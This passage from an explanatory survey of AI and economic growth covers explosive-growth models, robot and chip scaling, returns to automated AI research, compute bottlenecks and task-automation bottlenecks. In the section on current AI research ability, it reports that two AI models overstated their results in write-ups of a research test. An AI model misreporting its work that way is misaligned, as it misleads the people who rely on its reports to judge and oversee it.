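The outcome changes when firms can invest in more capital. More machines produce more output, which generates more data. The data makes machines more productive in the tasks they already do and lets them take over others, which raises output and investment again. In terms of the AK model, data keeps raising A. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output becomes unbounded in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements, data has diminishing returns, and capital wears out quickly. The result does not require labour and capital to be easy substitutes at any given moment, because the set of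 tasks that machines do keeps growing. Wages, however, stagnate in the long run.

A finite date can still be very far away. The proof also assumes that enough data will eventually let machines do any task and that more data always makes them more productive. Real machines take time to build. Suppose each unit of capital produces A units of new capital a year, and new capital takes six months to become usable. If A is 2, capital grows at a rate of 1.1 a year, compounded continuously. If A is 10, the rate is only about 2.7. Better data can shorten the delay only if it speeds up construction as well as making machines more productive.

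### How fast chips and robots could multiply

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, makes the most detailed estimate of how fast machines could reproduce. Binder combines government tables of purchases among about 400 American industries with data on each industry's equipment to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand using existing methods. The table, from the longer series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds obstacles to this expansion one at a time.

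| Assumptions | Doubling time with current factory hours | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and chips | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Plus consumption of about half of output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

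The last row corresponds to growth of 26 and 38 percent a year. Both rates are much faster than the AK model gives for the present American economy, partly because the mix of industries differs. Machinery would make up 17 percent of output instead of 1 percent, and construction about 20 percent instead of 5 percent.

The other reason is saving. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If that continued, growth would be at most about 12 percent a year, even with factories running day and night. Binder argues that countries and companies would reinvest far more, for fear of falling behind rivals. High returns would encourage this, but Trammell and Korinek point out that higher interest rates can lower saving as well as raise it. Explosive growth in this calculation therefore requires much more saving as well as full automation.

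Binder also measures physical output, not GDP, and assumes that the economy has already shifted towards heavy industry. That shift would take time. Starting from today's economy, total production would need several years to double, and electricity generation would need about four.

Firms could also redesign production around cheap machine labour. They could drop offices and driver cabs, for instance, or return to older methods that used more workers and less equipment. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates doubling times of four to eight months if they did. Much faster reproduction is physically possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in under 48 hours, though duckweed, unlike an industrial economy, does not have to build chip factories.

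Chips may be the hardest part to multiply. Trammell and Korinek report that the stock of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. But the rest of the economy paid for those chips and people helped make them, so this rate doesn't measure self-reproduction. Information-processing equipment is still less than 2 percent of US GDP, so its share can grow for a while, but not forever. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, but acknowledged not having studied the problem in detail.

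Computing might be cheap. On the central estimate of the brain's computing power, a $425,000 server installation could do the thinking of more than a hundred workers and pay for itself in about a week. If the work took 100 times as much computing, the installation would take about two years to pay for itself. Physical work also needs robots. A $30,000 humanoid that replaced labour worth $30 an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in six weeks. These calculations show how profitable the first capable robots would be, but they don't show how fast the number of robots could double, because wages would change and factories take time to build.

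Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, give figures for actual production:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

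The figure for humanoids is a poor guide, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want them for research or marketing. The total number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, according to *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They tentatively estimate that the number of robots able to build more robots could double in about a year.

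Denain and Rivière estimate that if demand for capable robots surged at the end of 2027, factories could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These estimates assume that people still run the factories. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The supply of precision gears for robot joints currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Ten million humanoids working day and night would supply as many hours as about 44 million full-time workers, roughly a quarter of the American labour force, but most humanoids on sale in early 2026 could do little useful work.

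## What happens when AI does the research

AI that did research would keep improving designs, whereas factories that build more factories only multiply existing ones. The extra output would pay for more AI, which would do more research. Davidson argued in 2021 that this would restore the feedback loop that sped up growth before fertility fell, with AI systems replacing the extra people who once came up with new ideas.

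By default, Davidson expects that growth would accelerate again, but, as in Kremer's model, only if ideas didn't get harder to find too quickly.

### What a hundredfold increase in research would do

Suppose AI multiplies the economy's research effort by 100 overnight, and effort then stays there. Also assume that total factor productivity (TFP) had been growing by 1 percent a year, that nobody duplicates anyone's work, and that β is 3.1, the estimate by Bloom and his colleagues for the United States.

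| Years after the increase | TFP growth per year | TFP (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 24% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3% | 3.1 |
| 32 | 1% | 4.4 |

Growth looks explosive in the first few years. It would look less so if the example included the time firms take to put inventions to use. After about 32 years, growth is back to 1 percent. A hundredfold increase in research therefore has an enormous level effect but doesn't permanently raise the growth rate.

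For a sustained acceleration, the AI research workforce has to keep growing, and its ideas have to raise output enough to fund that growth. With a β of 3.1, research alone cannot raise output that much. Suppose better technology raises output by 10 percent, which buys 10 percent more AI researchers. They eventually improve technology by about another 3 percent, which buys 3 percent more researchers, who improve it by 1 percent, and the gains keep shrinking toward zero. If β were 0.5, the same initial 10 percent would lead to a further gain of 20 percent, then 40 percent, and growth would explode.

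But the average β for the economy may be the wrong one to use. AI runs on software and computer chips, and both have improved much faster for each increase in research than technology in general has.

### Adding up the feedback loops

Davidson returned to the question with three co-authors. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in different sectors separately, because progress in one can speed up research in the others. With four activities (production, software research, hardware research and all other research), growth explodes if:

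f_P + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_G/(w × β_G) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in production (P), software research (S), hardware research (H) or general research (G). Each β measures diminishing returns in the corresponding kind of research, and w is labour's share of income, about 0.6.

Effective computing is the amount of hardware multiplied by its quality and by the efficiency of the software. Each term is the further percentage increase in effective computing that a 1 percent increase eventually produces through one route.

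- In production, AI does a share f_P of the tasks, so output rises by f_P percent once other capital has caught up. Firms then buy that much more hardware.
- In software research, effort rises by f_S percent. Dividing by β_S gives the resulting improvement in software.
- Hardware research works in the same way, with its own β.
- In general research, TFP rises by f_G/β_G percent. Output rises by more than that, because people invest part of the gain in additional capital. Dividing by w allows for this.

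If the four together return more than 1 percent, every round is larger than the last. The β values that Davidson and his co-authors use make the routes very unequal:

| Activity | β | Its term in the sum if AI did all the work |
|---|---|---|
| Production | none | 1 |
| Software research | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.54 |

The last column adds up to 7.54. If AI did the same share of every activity, growth would explode once that share passed 1/7.54, or about 13 percent. The threshold would be 1/6, or 17 percent, if AI worked only on software and hardware research, and 20 percent if it worked only on hardware research. Automating all general research alone would not be enough, because that term never exceeds 0.54 and the total must pass 1.

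These thresholds are surprisingly low, almost entirely because of hardware. A β of 0.2 means that 1 percent more research eventually makes chips 5 percent better. This probably overstates what human research achieved, because engineers have long used computers to design chips. Between 1971 and 2010, chip density grew by about 35 percent a year and measured research effort by about 7 percent. If design software already did a tenth of the work and improved as fast as the chips it ran on, actual research effort grew by nearly 10 percent a year. β would then be 0.28, and the threshold for hardware alone would be 28 percent. The thresholds also assume that chips can keep improving as they did in the past.

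Software has no such margin, because with β_S at 1, automating all software research gives a sum of exactly 1. Growth in effective computing then neither accelerates nor fades. (Full automation of production alone also gives a sum of 1, which is why the AK model gives steady growth.) Any contribution from elsewhere raises the sum above 1, and growth accelerates. In a simulation calibrated to recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5 percent of everything else, and the model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. The sum is 1.33, and hardware research provides three quarters of the excess over 1.

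For much of those six years, GDP would lag far behind AI. AI does only 5 percent of production and general research in the simulation, so the same formula implies that each tenfold increase in effective computing eventually raises output by only about 19 percent. Output still explodes in the end because effective computing goes to infinity.

This version of the condition assumes no bottlenecks, so a task that AI cannot do keeps the same weight however much AI speeds up the others. With bottlenecks, that task would gain weight as the others sped up. Davidson and his co-authors find that an explosion can still happen in that case if automation advances fast enough.

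### Returns to software research

Software is so close to the boundary that small changes in the estimate of its β matter a great deal. Researchers usually report the returns to research, λ/β, where λ again allows for duplicated effort. Returns of 1 mean that each doubling of research effort eventually doubles the quality of the software. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, returns above 1 would make AI progress accelerate. Many AI researchers call this a software-driven intelligence explosion, which is distinct from explosive economic growth.

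Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects published estimates and adds one for the cost of running language models:

| What researchers were improving | Central estimate of returns | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Training of language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
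| Running of language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the five ranges include 1. The highest estimate is for language models, which are also closest to the AI systems in question.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate what such returns would mean after full automation. Several of them work at OpenAI or Anthropic. They average estimates from three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, the pace of progress rises with software quality to the power of 0.39, so each doubling of quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

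The λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, while economists normally expect some of them to duplicate each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same returns, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still extremely fast, so the choice of λ matters much less than whether returns exceed 1. With the original figures, the doublings would also reach infinite quality after 19 months, a sign that returns must fall at some point.

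Returns may already be lower than estimated. AI companies were buying far more computing power while they improved their software, and some improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help mainly at large scale. If more chips made the software advances possible, researchers contributed less than the estimates imply, and progress on a fixed stock of chips would be slower. The estimates also rely on rough measures of effort, such as the number of people publishing papers in a field. But most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including these would raise the estimated returns.

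### Better researchers or more of them

If a model measures software quality with a single number, a better AI is equivalent to more copies of a worse one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than one of the field's best scientists. His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the people who do the remaining tasks limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

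Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon, a statistic from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. From the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work left to people. Software accounts for 46 percent of the improvement. The rest comes from increases in the computing power used for training, which would not continue with a fixed stock of chips.

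On these figures, the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. In 49 percent of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, both exceed the threshold of 1, though Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The capability estimate looks less reliable, even though it is further above the threshold, because it relies on 96 test tasks to represent the whole range of AI research, including projects much longer than any of them. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

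### Whether AI progress already sustains itself

The estimates so far mostly concern a future in which AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether today's models improve their successors enough to keep AI progress accelerating without adding people or chips.

Cunningham and his co-authors assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which gives returns of 1. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, by about 7 points. For progress to continue at the same pace without extra inputs, those 7 points would have to triple research productivity, a gain of about 15 percent per point. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham's team estimates that the gain has been about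 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, so 7 points would not quite double productivity.

On this calculation, AI progress would not yet be self-sustaining, but the result depends on uncertain estimates of software progress and research effort. Other estimates have software efficiency improving tenfold a year. If research effort was still only tripling, returns would be 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the current 9 percent would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that effort would lower the returns and raise the threshold.

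The productivity figures are also uncertain. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain from one of its models. Cunningham and colleagues consider such numbers hard to interpret but see a clear upward trend.

Even a real acceleration could be short. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, optimisation can at most double its speed. AI might also be good at improving only some parts of the software. If two steps use equal amounts of computing, improving one of them can cut the total by at most half. Cunningham and his co-authors call these episodes growth spurts, known as level effects when discussing the whole economy.

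### Whether computing power would limit AI research

If AI could do expert research at the cost of running today's models, expert thinking would no longer be scarce. Chan and his co-authors divide the amount of text OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the amount a model produces on a day's worth of research tasks, and get the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But these AI researchers would also need computing power to test their ideas by training models. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to rapid progress through software alone.

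The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and research labour. If σ is above 1, careful design can make up for running fewer experiments, and returns above 1 are enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps useful research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then explode only if β were negative, meaning ideas got easier to find as knowledge grew.

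Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these changes imply a σ of 2.58, which would make computing and researchers easy substitutes.

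Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, assuming that useful research requires experiments close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that such experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

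Both results come from the same 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research used a third as much computing as training at every company and in every year. Cunningham and his co-authors cite a later estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. An error in the level of the assumed ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort the second result. The study clearly shows what the disagreement depends on but does little to settle it.

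It is unclear how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small scales for some purposes, and AI might get better at this, but Chan and colleagues point out that low-cost experiments may reveal little about much larger systems. Time could also limit progress, since training a frontier model can take three months or more. If every improvement needed a new model, there could be only about four generations a year, though developers can also improve a model after its initial training.

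More chips would allow more experiments, but the number companies can buy depends on the rest of the economy. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Companies can keep that up for a while by attracting a larger share of the world's investment. After that, their spending can grow only as fast as the economy does, and any faster growth in computing power would have to come from better or cheaper chips.

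### How much research AI can do now

AI already does much of the routine work at the companies that build it. Chan and his co-authors report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the approved code at Anthropic in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision is a more relevant measure, and by Anthropic's own account it rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

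As a rough guide, 26 percent would add 0.26 to the sum in the explosion condition, well short of the 1 required. The figure also covers only software research at one company, which is a very small part of the world's research, and it doesn't cover chips. But it rose 25 percentage points in five months, so its present level is a poor guide to the next few years.

Tests of open-ended research have gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, contrasts this with agents' progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

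*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method. Two papers and one training method are a tiny sample, and models change quickly. Still, these tests measure something closer to the work that would have to drive an intelligence explosion than lines of code do.

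Results in mathematics look very different. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). This shows that AI can do original research. But mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a finished proof, so an agent can cheaply make thousands of attempts and discard the ones that fail. Testing a new training method requires an expensive experiment, and testing a new drug takes years of trials.

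### From faster AI to faster economic growth

AI progress could therefore speed up a great deal before economic growth did. Cunningham and his co-authors model this by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which help produce everything else. If the narrow ones improved faster and faster while the broad ones stalled for lack of suitable data, there would be an intelligence explosion with little effect on GDP. They acknowledge that the split is too clean, because better coding and mathematics have some economic value and may help with other work. But a lack of data could plausibly hold back the broad capabilities. An AI agent can learn quickly whether a change to a program makes it faster, while feedback in biology is slower, noisier and more expensive.

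A discovery can also be remarkable without being worth much. In October 2026 a model at Anthropic produced a proof about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The proof overturned computer scientists' long-standing assumption that the number of steps must grow roughly as the square of the list's length. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) reduces the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, which saves less than 2 percent of the steps for a list of a billion numbers.

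Conversely, AI progress could accelerate for economic reasons before GDP noticeably changed. Better models bring an AI company more revenue, which it can spend on more chips and data for the next models. This loop can run inside a single company while its sales are still too small to show up in national statistics. The revenue of leading AI companies has grown roughly threefold a year, although investors still finance most of their spending.

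For GDP to grow faster, AI has to take over production, as in the previous section, or research outside computing, where β is about 3. Suppose the effective AI research workforce doubled every year. If it did 5 percent of general research, it would eventually raise annual TFP growth by about 1 percentage point. At 20 percent it would add about 4.5 points, and at 100 percent about 22. The same rapid progress in AI could raise growth modestly or bring it close to explosive, depending on how much of the world's research AI can do. These figures assume that the work left to people never slows the rest.

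## How tasks that resist automation hold growth back

When one part of an economy becomes more productive and another does not, the lagging part takes up a growing share of the work and eventually limits how fast the whole economy can grow. This effect is called Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. The classic example is a string quartet, which takes the same number of musicians the same amount of time to perform as it did in Beethoven's day. Musicians' pay still has to rise, because they could otherwise leave for better-paid work in industries where productivity has grown. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods.

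The effect on growth is easiest to see in an economy where half the workers make goods, half look after people, and everyone wants goods and care in fixed proportions. Productivity in goods then doubles repeatedly, while productivity in care never changes.

| Productivity in goods (start = 1) | Share of workers in care | Total output (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 |
| 2 | 67% | 133 |
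| 4 | 80% | 160 |
| 8 | 89% | 178 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 200 |

Each time productivity in goods doubles, some goods workers can move into care, but fewer are left to move each time. If productivity in goods rose by 4 percent a year, total growth would start at 2 percent and fall below half a percent within about 53 years.

The same thing can happen with tasks inside a firm. Kremer, whose population model came up earlier, modeled this in 1993, inspired partly by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Cold weather made the shuttle's rubber seals, or O-rings, brittle, so they leaked and the shuttle exploded, as Conversable Economist recounts. For AI and growth, the O-ring is any essential work that machines still cannot do.

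### What unlimited output of some tasks would add

Suppose AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Let Y₁ be the output of those tasks and Y₀ the output of all the others. With the same kind of production function as before, total output Y is given by:

Y^ρ = a₁ × Y₁^ρ + a₀ × Y₀^ρ, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, then ρ is negative, so Y₁^ρ approaches zero as Y₁ goes to infinity. Only the other term is left, so total output stays finite.

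The size of the gain depends on how much the economy was spending on those tasks. In a competitive economy, a group's share of total cost equals its term in the equation divided by Y^ρ. If the tasks that AI takes over have a cost share of s, the other term equals (1 − s) × Y^ρ. Once the AI term has vanished:

new Y^ρ = (1 − s) × old Y^ρ

Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives the gain:

new Y / old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

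In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti apply this formula to two examples. The first is software, which is about 2 percent of American GDP. The second is cognitive work, which they roughly measure as half of all labour income, or about a third of GDP.

| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
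| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |

The paper reports 18 percent for cognitive work at a σ of 0.3, but its formula gives 19 percent. At a σ of 1, no task is essential and the gain would be infinite.

These gains raise the level of output, not its long-run growth rate, and those in the top row are small considering that they assume infinite productivity. But the calculation leaves out what the replaced workers do next. If everyone who did cognitive work moved to the remaining human tasks and was equally good at them, the 19 percent gain would become 48 percent, and the 50 percent gain would become 100 percent. If workers did not move, the 100-fold gain that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated would be tenfold.

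### How steady automation gives steady growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2019) models an economy in which machines gradually take over a fixed list of tasks. Machines do some of the tasks and people do the rest. Neither gets better at any given task, and the only change is that machines take over more of the list.

As people's share of the list shrinks, the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer tasks, so each of those tasks gets more labour. There are also fewer scarce tasks left to hold back the others. Together, these two effects make each worker count for more:

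growth of effective labour per worker = x / (1 − σ)

Here x is the automation rate, the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With x at 1.7 percent and σ at 0.3, effective labour grows by 2.4 percent a year. Machines have to cover more tasks each year, so their number or quality has to grow to keep pace.

A constant automation rate therefore gives constant growth, even as machines go from doing a third of all tasks to doing most of them. This is one possible explanation for why 150 years of automation left the American growth rate unchanged. Growth accelerates only if automation speeds up. If machines eventually did every task, no human task would limit output, and output would be proportional to capital, as in the AK model.

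### What automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti extend this model by letting machines and people improve at their tasks, and use it to work out how much of American growth came from automation. Their data cover private business and agriculture since 1950, and computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017.

Official statistics don't record which tasks machines did in a given year, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. The tool listed at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimated how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share of tasks not done by machines therefore fell by an average of 1.7 percent a year.

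In private business, effective labour per worker grew by 2.3 percent a year. Automation at that rate accounts for 2.4 percentage points, which leaves about −0.1 points for people getting better at their tasks and for every other source of productivity growth. Total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.2 percent a year, and the difference between that and −0.1 must come from machines improving faster than people at the tasks they already do. Since capital earned 35 percent of income, machines must have improved by about 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did.

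In this account, a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The firm gains later because the machine keeps improving, which the worker would not have done.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but never taken over another task. The tasks they already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 percent. With σ at 0.3, at least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The loss would have been 57 percent with σ at 0.1 and 134 percent with σ at 0.5, in which case TFP would have fallen.

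The dates from ChatGPT are a more serious weakness. If the true automation rate was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and other sources could explain nearly all TFP growth. The printed prompt for motor vehicles includes an instruction to consider the fraction of farms that had automated each task, presumably left over from the agriculture version. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The January version put the lead of machines at 5 points or more in every sector, but by March the minimum was about 3.

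### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They set σ at 0.3 and β, which measures diminishing returns to research, at 3.

One simulation continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. The other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and output becomes infinite shortly before 2060. In a newer run of the fast case, which Jones presented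 in May 2026, growth climbs to 13 percent instead of 10.

The dates in the fast simulation are hard to take literally because it starts around 2020 with 4.2 percent growth, far faster than the American economy has grown since. Switching to this path at a later date would delay the explosion in growth.

Whether growth explodes at all depends on whether machines can eventually do everything. For the slower simulation, the possibilities are:

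| Tasks left to people in the long run | Capital's share of income | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent, permanently | Falls to zero | 0.5% |
| A share that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Stays near 36% | 19% |
| None | Rises to 100% | Infinite at a finite date |

For about the first 75 years, these paths are practically identical, so no one could tell from growth statistics which one the economy was on.

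It may seem odd that a simulation in which growth barely changes for fifty years ends up at 19 percent. The figure comes from a formula that applies when the human share keeps shrinking:

long-run growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth, assumed to be 1 percent a year, and Φ measures how strongly each round of ideas, automation and output feeds the next. Φ plays the same role as the sum that determined whether growth explodes when AI does research, but it also accounts for bottlenecks. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ is 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one, where it is close enough to 1 that small changes in it have a large effect on growth. If Φ were 0.9, long-run growth would be 9 percent a year, or zero if the population stopped growing.

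Jones and Tonetti approximate Φ by adding 0.5, the percentage by which they assume workers improve each year, to x/(1 − σ) and dividing the sum by 3, the initial percentage growth rate of total output. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases Φ from about 1 to 1.3. Even the historical pace of automation would then eventually lead to an explosion, though a distant one. The slow simulation is therefore a useful guide to the next few decades if automation continues as before, but it provides almost no reliable information about the long run.

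Even with permanent weak links, output could rise far above today's level. If people now do 19 percent of tasks and will always do 3 percent, the model's equations imply that unlimited machine output in everything else would make output per person about 18 times as high. That is growth of about 3 percent a year if spread over a century, or 10 percent a year over thirty years. It would still be a level effect, because growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, but people living through the rise would have trouble distinguishing it from a sustained acceleration.

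### How well economists know σ

Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily capital replaces labour overall. They cite a 2022 survey of such studies by Gechert and colleagues, with an average estimate of 0.3, and two other recent papers, with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These figures should be upper limits for σ between tasks. When wages rise, a firm can do less of the tasks that need people or give some of those tasks to machines. The studies count both responses, but σ between tasks covers only the first.

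They also point to computers, whose share of income rose in the late 1990s but has since fallen. If computing easily replaced other inputs, its share should have kept rising as prices fell. This is decent evidence that σ is below 1, but poor evidence for any particular value, because the share also depends on how many tasks computers do. Prices were also falling in the 1990s, so new uses probably explain why the share rose then.

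Jones has also used different values of σ in different places. The claim in the slides that infinite software would make Americans 2 percent richer requires a σ of 0.5. According to Conversable Economist, the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* calculates that automating all cognitive labour, which it takes to be half of all inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives that figure when σ is 0.2, but with a σ of 0.5 the same change would double GDP.

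All these estimates come from periods when relative costs changed by moderate amounts, so applying them to tasks whose cost falls to zero means extrapolating far beyond the data. If care cost a thousand times as much as everything else, people might find ways to need less of it, and firms would certainly try to redesign any product that depended on it. But some tasks might also be more essential than past data suggest. A σ below 1 seems likely, but it is still unclear whether the gain from automating cognitive work is closer to a fifth or a doubling.

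### Whether automation could outrun the bottlenecks

Many critics accept that weak links slow growth but dispute how long they will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, argues that the historical automation rate is a poor guide because earlier machines did single tasks, while current AI can learn many. The data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from such systems. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep rewiring old buildings, running kindergartens and comforting patients with dementia for several decades. The post predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040.

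The disagreement is more about x, the automation rate, than about the model. In the fast simulation, x starts at about 4 percent a year. To cut people's share of tasks from 19 percent to 1 percent in five years, machines would have to take over about 45 percent of the remaining tasks every year, a rate far outside past experience. Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes, but their model does not rule out faster automation.

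The evidence for such rapid change is much stronger for computer work than for physical work. Bayesian Investor relies partly on METR's time horizons, which measure AI's performance on computer tasks, and asserts that the trend extends to physical tasks. It may, but robots on sale in 2026 show little sign of it yet. Jones offers self-driving cars as a warning, because more than 20 years have passed since driverless vehicles competed in a 2005 contest run by DARPA, an American defence research agency. Jones also cites radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but their number and pay have since risen because reading scans is only part of the job.

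Coey raises a different problem. Research in the model improves machines according to a fixed pattern across tasks, but in reality, inventors stand to gain more from removing a bottleneck the more it limits output. This criticism is fair, although firms have always had that incentive, so the historical automation rate already includes some of its effect. Coey also suggests that AI might make research more productive, and might help people do the bottleneck tasks better instead of replacing them. In the model, better machines don't directly help workers at those tasks. If AI made an electrician twice as fast at rewiring a building, it would ease a bottleneck without automating the task.

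Bottlenecks do not prevent very fast growth if machines remove them quickly enough, as Davidson and colleagues found for AI research. The formula x/(1 − σ) shows how this can happen. Suppose machines multiply or improve fast enough to keep up. To keep output per person growing by 30 percent a year, they would have to take over this share of the remaining human tasks each year:

| σ | Remaining human tasks automated each year |
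|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 12% |

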